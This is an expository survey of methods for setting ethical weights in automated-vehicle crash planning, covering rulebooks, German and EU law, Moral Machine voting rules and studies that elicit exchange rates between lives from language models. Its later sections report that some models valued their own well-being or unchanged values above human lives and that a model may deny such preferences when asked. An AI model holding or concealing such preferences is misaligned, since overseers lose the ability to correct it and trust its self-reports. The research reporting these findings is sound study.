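The original rulebooks could only judge a drive afterwards. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning by giving each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho_r$, which turns the possible violations into one number, and a tolerance $\gamma_r$. The violation that counts for a trajectory $\tau$ is

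$$\max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences never form a cycle, so a planner cannot go round in circles as it could under limited aggregation.

In the main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The most important rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and the severity of a violation is the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort.

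| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Violation if someone does | Expected violation | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe. Which manoeuvre wins therefore depends on the risk measure. If the lane rule tolerates less than a metre of deviation, the results are:

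| Test for the collision rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Expected violation of at most 0.3 | Keep going |
| Chance of a collision of at most 0.001 | Keep going |
| Worst possible violation of at most 200 | Slow gently |
| No possibility of a collision | Brake to a stop |

If the lane rule allows a full metre, moving sideways is the best option under the last two tests and ties with continuing under the first two.

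Wongpiromsarn argues that a rulebook makes such choices easier to explain to regulators, because one can point to the rule and tolerance that decided them. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, but the first two results in the table are hard to defend. The rulebook ranks a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian at 15 metres per second as better than moving a metre sideways, because the collision risk is within its tolerance and so counts as zero. If there is no oncoming traffic, moving over would be safer for the pedestrians and no worse for anyone else, so the rulebook's choice is dominated.

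The lane rule is partly a proxy for danger to other drivers. Wongpiromsarn mentions an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. But a rule that measures only the deviation in metres penalises a swerve just as much when the other lane is empty. A designer could replace it with a rule about the risk to oncoming traffic, or set a much lower tolerance for collisions with people.

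### German law on unavoidable accidents

The German government's Ethics Commission considered these questions before any of the planners existed. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents, though the same rule allows that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable. The rule also forbids people who help create the risks of travel from sacrificing those who do not. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, notes in its summary of the report that distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution are impermissible.

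The first two parts of the rule seem to conflict, because software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes injure one person instead of several. The Commission answered that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which can benefit everybody in prospect even though it harms a few. It thought the programming could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally. This is the ex ante Pareto argument for death-minimising cars. The Commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one identified person to save several.

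The Commission's rules were only recommendations, but in 2021 Parliament passed binding ones in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. Hölzer describes three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. Hölzer's description does not include a ban on considering how many people are at risk.

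### Whether a planner that minimises total risk complies

A planner that minimises total risk fits the first requirement of section 1e well. Geisslinger's full cost function fits it less well, because it can raise one person's risk from 0.1 to 0.5 to make risks more equal, without helping anyone, and that does not reduce harm.

The second requirement is a problem for the harm scale. Suppose a car must either kill one person or seriously but not fatally injure two others. The scale scores each of these harms as 1, so the planner calculates a total of 1 for the death and 2 for the injuries, and chooses the death. A court could well find that this does not give human life the highest priority. Giving death a much greater weight than serious injury would fix this, but the designers would then have to make the comparison that Geisslinger and colleagues avoided.

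The planner appears to meet the third requirement because it does not use age, gender or health. It treats cyclists differently from drivers, but the difference comes from how they are travelling. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. A child may therefore be at greater risk even though the code does not use age, and the ban on weighting does not clearly cover this.

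Offsetting is harder to judge because the same formula applies to everyday driving and to emergencies. Moving a car slightly away from a cyclist and towards a truck resembles the general programming that the Commission allowed. But the formula could also steer the car into one person on the pavement to spare three in the road, which the Commission prohibited. The 2006 aviation judgment gives that prohibition some constitutional support. The wording of section 1e may permit such a manoeuvre, but a manufacturer would take a considerable legal risk by relying on that wording.

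Geisslinger's cost function does not distinguish people already in danger from people the car would newly endanger. The cap applies to everyone and stops applying when every option exceeds it. The responsibility term only gives a bystander somewhat more weight than someone who broke a rule. To follow the Commission, designers would have to add a filter that protects people the car would newly endanger, and keep it active even when every option exceeds the cap.

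The Commission's condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is also hard to meet. Rule U in the earlier example would fail it, because it saved lives but doubled the risk to pedestrians who never ride in the cars. Whether the collective planner meets the condition depends on the baseline. The planner makes the passenger less safe than an egoistic planner would, but it could still make everybody safer than human drivers do.

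### The European Union and the United Kingdom

UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the EU, sets strict conditions for steering to avoid a crash. It covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, whereas section 1e covers cars that need no driver within their approved conditions. Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz, thinks this difference matters little in an emergency, because asking a driver to take over moments before a crash is pointless. A total-risk planner would not satisfy the regulation on its own, because the regulation forbids an evasive maneuver that causes another collision, however many people the maneuver would save.

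EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, bans weighting by personal characteristics, as German law does. It adds that protecting people outside the vehicle must not be subordinate to protecting those inside. This rule would make a selfish planner unlawful, but a planner that counts every road user's risk equally would meet this condition. Geisslinger and colleagues set out to follow the twenty recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which are independent advice and not law.

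The United Kingdom has no comparable rule about distributing unavoidable harm. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A planner could meet that standard on average and still shift some risk from passengers to pedestrians, so it matters whether the principles also set a standard for each group of road users. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

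## Taking the weights from surveys or from language models

Many of the rules above contain a number that somebody has to choose. For instance, the vehicle's choice between A and B depends on whether the pedestrian's weight is above 1.4, and no theorem sets that weight. Some researchers have proposed learning such numbers from people's answers to moral dilemmas. Others have looked for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can have a model make thousands of choices and work out which weights would best explain them, since nobody writes a welfare function for the model.

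### What people want from their own cars

In 2015 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. Their 2016 paper, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints with annotations, describes a conflict between people's moral views and the cars they would buy. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

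The plain sum is indifferent between one passenger and one pedestrian. The 23% could be a reason to give the passenger more weight, but it doesn't show how much more, because someone who gives her 1.01 times the pedestrian's weight and someone who gives her five times that weight would both disapprove. Some participants may also have weighed the two lives equally but objected to the swerve.

Respondents answered differently when asked about buying a car. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. In the sixth survey, the median was 59 for a car without government rules on such sacrifices and 21 for one that the law required to minimise casualties.

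Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring death-minimising cars could increase deaths by delaying the switch from human drivers. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year, cars that protect their passengers would kill 15, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 10. If the requirement delays the switch by a year, 85 more people die that year. After that, it saves five people a year, so it takes 17 years to make up for the delay.

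Participants were judging cars that hardly anyone had ridden in, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes might not last. A designer taking weights from such surveys would also have to choose between the moral judgements and the buying intentions. The moral judgements seem the better source, since pedestrians have no say in which car somebody buys, but few people might buy cars that follow a rule that ignores buyers' preferences.

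### A voting rule for crashes

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asks which they prefer. The outcomes differ in the number of victims and in features such as the victims' age, gender, health and species. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

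Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the site's data to build a decision rule. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, and describe each outcome by a list of numbers $x$, one for each feature.
2. Find a list of weights $\beta_i$ for each person $i$ that fits her choices. Her score for an outcome is $\beta_i \cdot x$, the sum of its features multiplied by her weights, plus some random noise.
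3. Average everyone's weights to get a single list, $\bar\beta$.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the averaged model to predict how often people would rank the available outcomes in each possible order. Treat these predictions as votes and apply a voting rule.

With the amount of noise they assume, the probability that person $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

$$\Phi(\beta_i \cdot x - \beta_i \cdot y)$$

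where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to choose either outcome. If $x$ scores one point higher, she chooses it about 84% of the time.

The car has only a fraction of a second for the fourth step, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that it doesn't need to choose among voting rules or simulate an election. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. This is because the noise is the same for every option, so any ranking that puts a higher-scoring option above a lower-scoring one is at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped. The car therefore only has to calculate $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each option and choose the option with the largest value.

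So the vote is a weighted sum. Like any fixed score, it cannot produce the cyclic answers that limited aggregation requires, no matter how many voters believe in limited aggregation.

The theorem concerns the votes that the averaged model predicts, which can differ from how the same people would vote. Suppose 60 of 100 people give the passenger, pedestrian and cyclist equal weight, and the other 40 give the pedestrian 2.5 times as much weight as each of the other two. The pedestrian's average weight is 1.6, which is above 1.4, so the rule selects B. If the 100 people voted directly, A would win by 60 to 40.

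Rachel Freedman and colleagues used survey weights only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of people a transplant. They derived the weights by asking 289 people to choose between eight types of kidney patient. Noothigattu and colleagues object to how Freedman's team turned those choices into weights, because even if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, treating the young patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable.

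### Whether popular weights are fair

One objection is that the public may be prejudiced. If most visitors to the Moral Machine would rather save an athlete than someone in poor health, a car that follows their votes will save the athlete, and German law forbids a car to weigh people by such characteristics. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have disagreed about the right principles for centuries, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. They would also use the vote only when there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

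Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggest that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. This works if the mistakes are independent. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging a dilemma correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider a majority and a minority whose members all agree within their own group. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is $\varphi$ and options vary equally in every direction, the groups disagree about a share $\varphi/\pi$ of all choices. When the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population, it gets its way in this share of the disputed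 choices:

$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

For a minority of 30%, the results are:

| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-sixth | 30% |
| Half | 26% |
| Five-sixths | 13% |

A minority that mostly agrees with everyone else therefore wins nearly its proportional share of the disputes, while one that disagrees about most things wins much less than its share.

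People can also misreport their views. Suppose drivers outnumber pedestrians. If pedestrians ask for more weight on pedestrian deaths, drivers can report less weight than they believe is right, and they can always cancel out the pedestrians' influence completely. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever a pair of reports is stable, meaning neither group could gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a research website have little reason to misreport, but they might if the results determined how real cars behave.

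One alternative is to pick a person at random and use her weights, much as some philosophers would hold a lottery to decide which group to rescue. A minority of 30% would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody could gain by lying. However, one person with cruel views could decide who dies.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving minorities a veto. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she accepts. A group making up a share $s$ of the voters can block an option if no member accepts it and all members prefer more than a share $1-s$ of the options to it.

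Suppose there are ten crash rules, numbered from the most protective of passengers to the most protective of pedestrians. Of 100 voters, 65 are passengers who prefer lower numbers and accept only the first four rules. The other 35 are pedestrians who prefer higher numbers and accept only the last four. A majority vote would choose rule 1. With vetoes, the pedestrians can block rules 1 to 3 and the passengers can block rules 5 to 10, which leaves rule 4.

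That seems a reasonable compromise, although a minority that objected to counting everyone's death equally would have the same veto. Dong and colleagues prefer a version in which an option becomes harder to block as more people accept it. This would weaken that minority's veto if most voters accepted equal treatment, but it would also weaken the vetoes of minorities with better reasons.

### Exchange rates between lives in language models

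To find the weights implied by a language model's choices, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, because the order of the options can affect the answer.

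They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The method resembles the second step of the voting rule, but it gives each outcome its own average utility $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ instead of building a score from features. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

For the largest models, the fitted utilities accounted well for most of the choices. Fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model chose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. The fitted utilities were also more alike among more capable models.

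To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes with different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X$$

Saving $N$ people in country $X$ is as good as saving $M$ people in country $Y$ when the two curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

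GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated about ten lives in the United States as equivalent to one in Japan. It ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and both above those in the United States. In a separate comparison of well-being, it ranked its own above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

Because utility is logarithmic in the number of lives saved, these weights would not produce a utilitarian rule even if every country had the same curve. Going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of saving either 10 people or 1,000 would therefore be as good as saving 100 for certain, although it saves 505 on average.

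Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's weights. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on US census records, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give the assembly's answers. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so training can change the weights. But the assembly's answers are a model's predictions about citizens, not decisions citizens reached after a real discussion.

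### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held when the question was translated, reworded or preceded by irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead. In four versions, they told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that it had to choose between two options to complete the piece. In a fifth, neutral version, the prompt contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before answering.

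They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in two experiments. One asked the models to compare countries, such as which is more democratic or has "better vibes". The other used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, and events affecting the AI itself. They measured the exchange rate between two outcomes by dividing one fitted utility by the other, then compared the largest and smallest rates across the five tasks. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models.

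| Model | Largest rate divided by smallest, median pair |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 |

The median of 2.47 covers all pairs of outcomes, not only pairs of lives. For exchanges between human life and money, the factor was 1.89. Both figures concern ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated numbers of lives, so one cannot use the 2.47 to correct the figure of ten American lives. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may be why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of more than 20 in four of the five models.

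The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The order within a category was less stable, especially for human lives. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to the AI's own values ranked above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay. This was true of two regions for a video script and of none for the other three tasks.

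Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have coherent values therefore holds up fairly well for large differences, such as that between saving a life and receiving money. It is much weaker for the exact exchange rates that a welfare function needs. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate differed by a factor of about 1.55 between tasks. If the pedestrian's weight was 1 in a news article and 1.55 in a school essay, the vehicle would choose A with the first weight and B with the second.

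Someone who thinks the model has fixed values could say that it was adapting its answers to what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read. Trhlik and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model might have stable values that its answers don't always express, but a designer would still not know which answers to take the weights from. Using the same prompt every time would make the weights more repeatable but would not show that they were right. Even the neutral prompt is not an obvious standard, because only the Reddit post produced results that differed more from those of the other tasks.

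### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models' choices in kidney allocation with those of people, using the same pairs of patients that earlier researchers had shown to members of the public. The team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, according to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The cases are also much simpler than those that official allocation scores handle.

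In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of people's answers favored the less popular patient in a pair, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers from each of the eight models with reported figures. If one model advised every hospital, the type of patient most people would pass over would almost never get the kidney, even when a substantial minority would have chosen that patient.

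The second experiment used eight patients, each either 30 or 70 years old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Most of the 289 people gave age the most weight, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank frequently and was in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B always chose the rare drinker, whatever the patients' age or health.

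Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a *lexicographic* rule, which considers a second trait only if the patients are tied on the first. But with two values for each trait, a weighted sum can give the same choices. If being young is worth 4 points, rarely drinking 2 and good health 1, the younger patient always wins, because the other two traits add up to only 3. One could tell the rules apart by making the age gap much smaller, for example 30 against 31. A lexicographic rule would still choose the younger patient, while the weighted sum might not.

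When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it much more often than the models did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still far less than people. Replacing the coin with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. This is a problem even if one disagrees with Taurek about coin tosses, because a confident answer hides the fact that many people find the choice hard.

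Like the exchange rates, the models' priorities changed even though the patients were the same. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking habits ahead of age when the earlier questions and answers were still in the conversation, but put age first when each question started a new conversation.

Training on people's choices improved the models' predictions. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, up from 58.0% before training. The models also began to choose coin flips, but over 60% of these were in cases where the person had made a choice.

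A *decision tree*, a simple program that sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 77.6% of the choices when there was no coin option. A hospital that wanted to use the public's weights could get about the same accuracy from a tree as from the best language model in the test. It could also publish the tree, so that patients could see which facts counted and challenge them.
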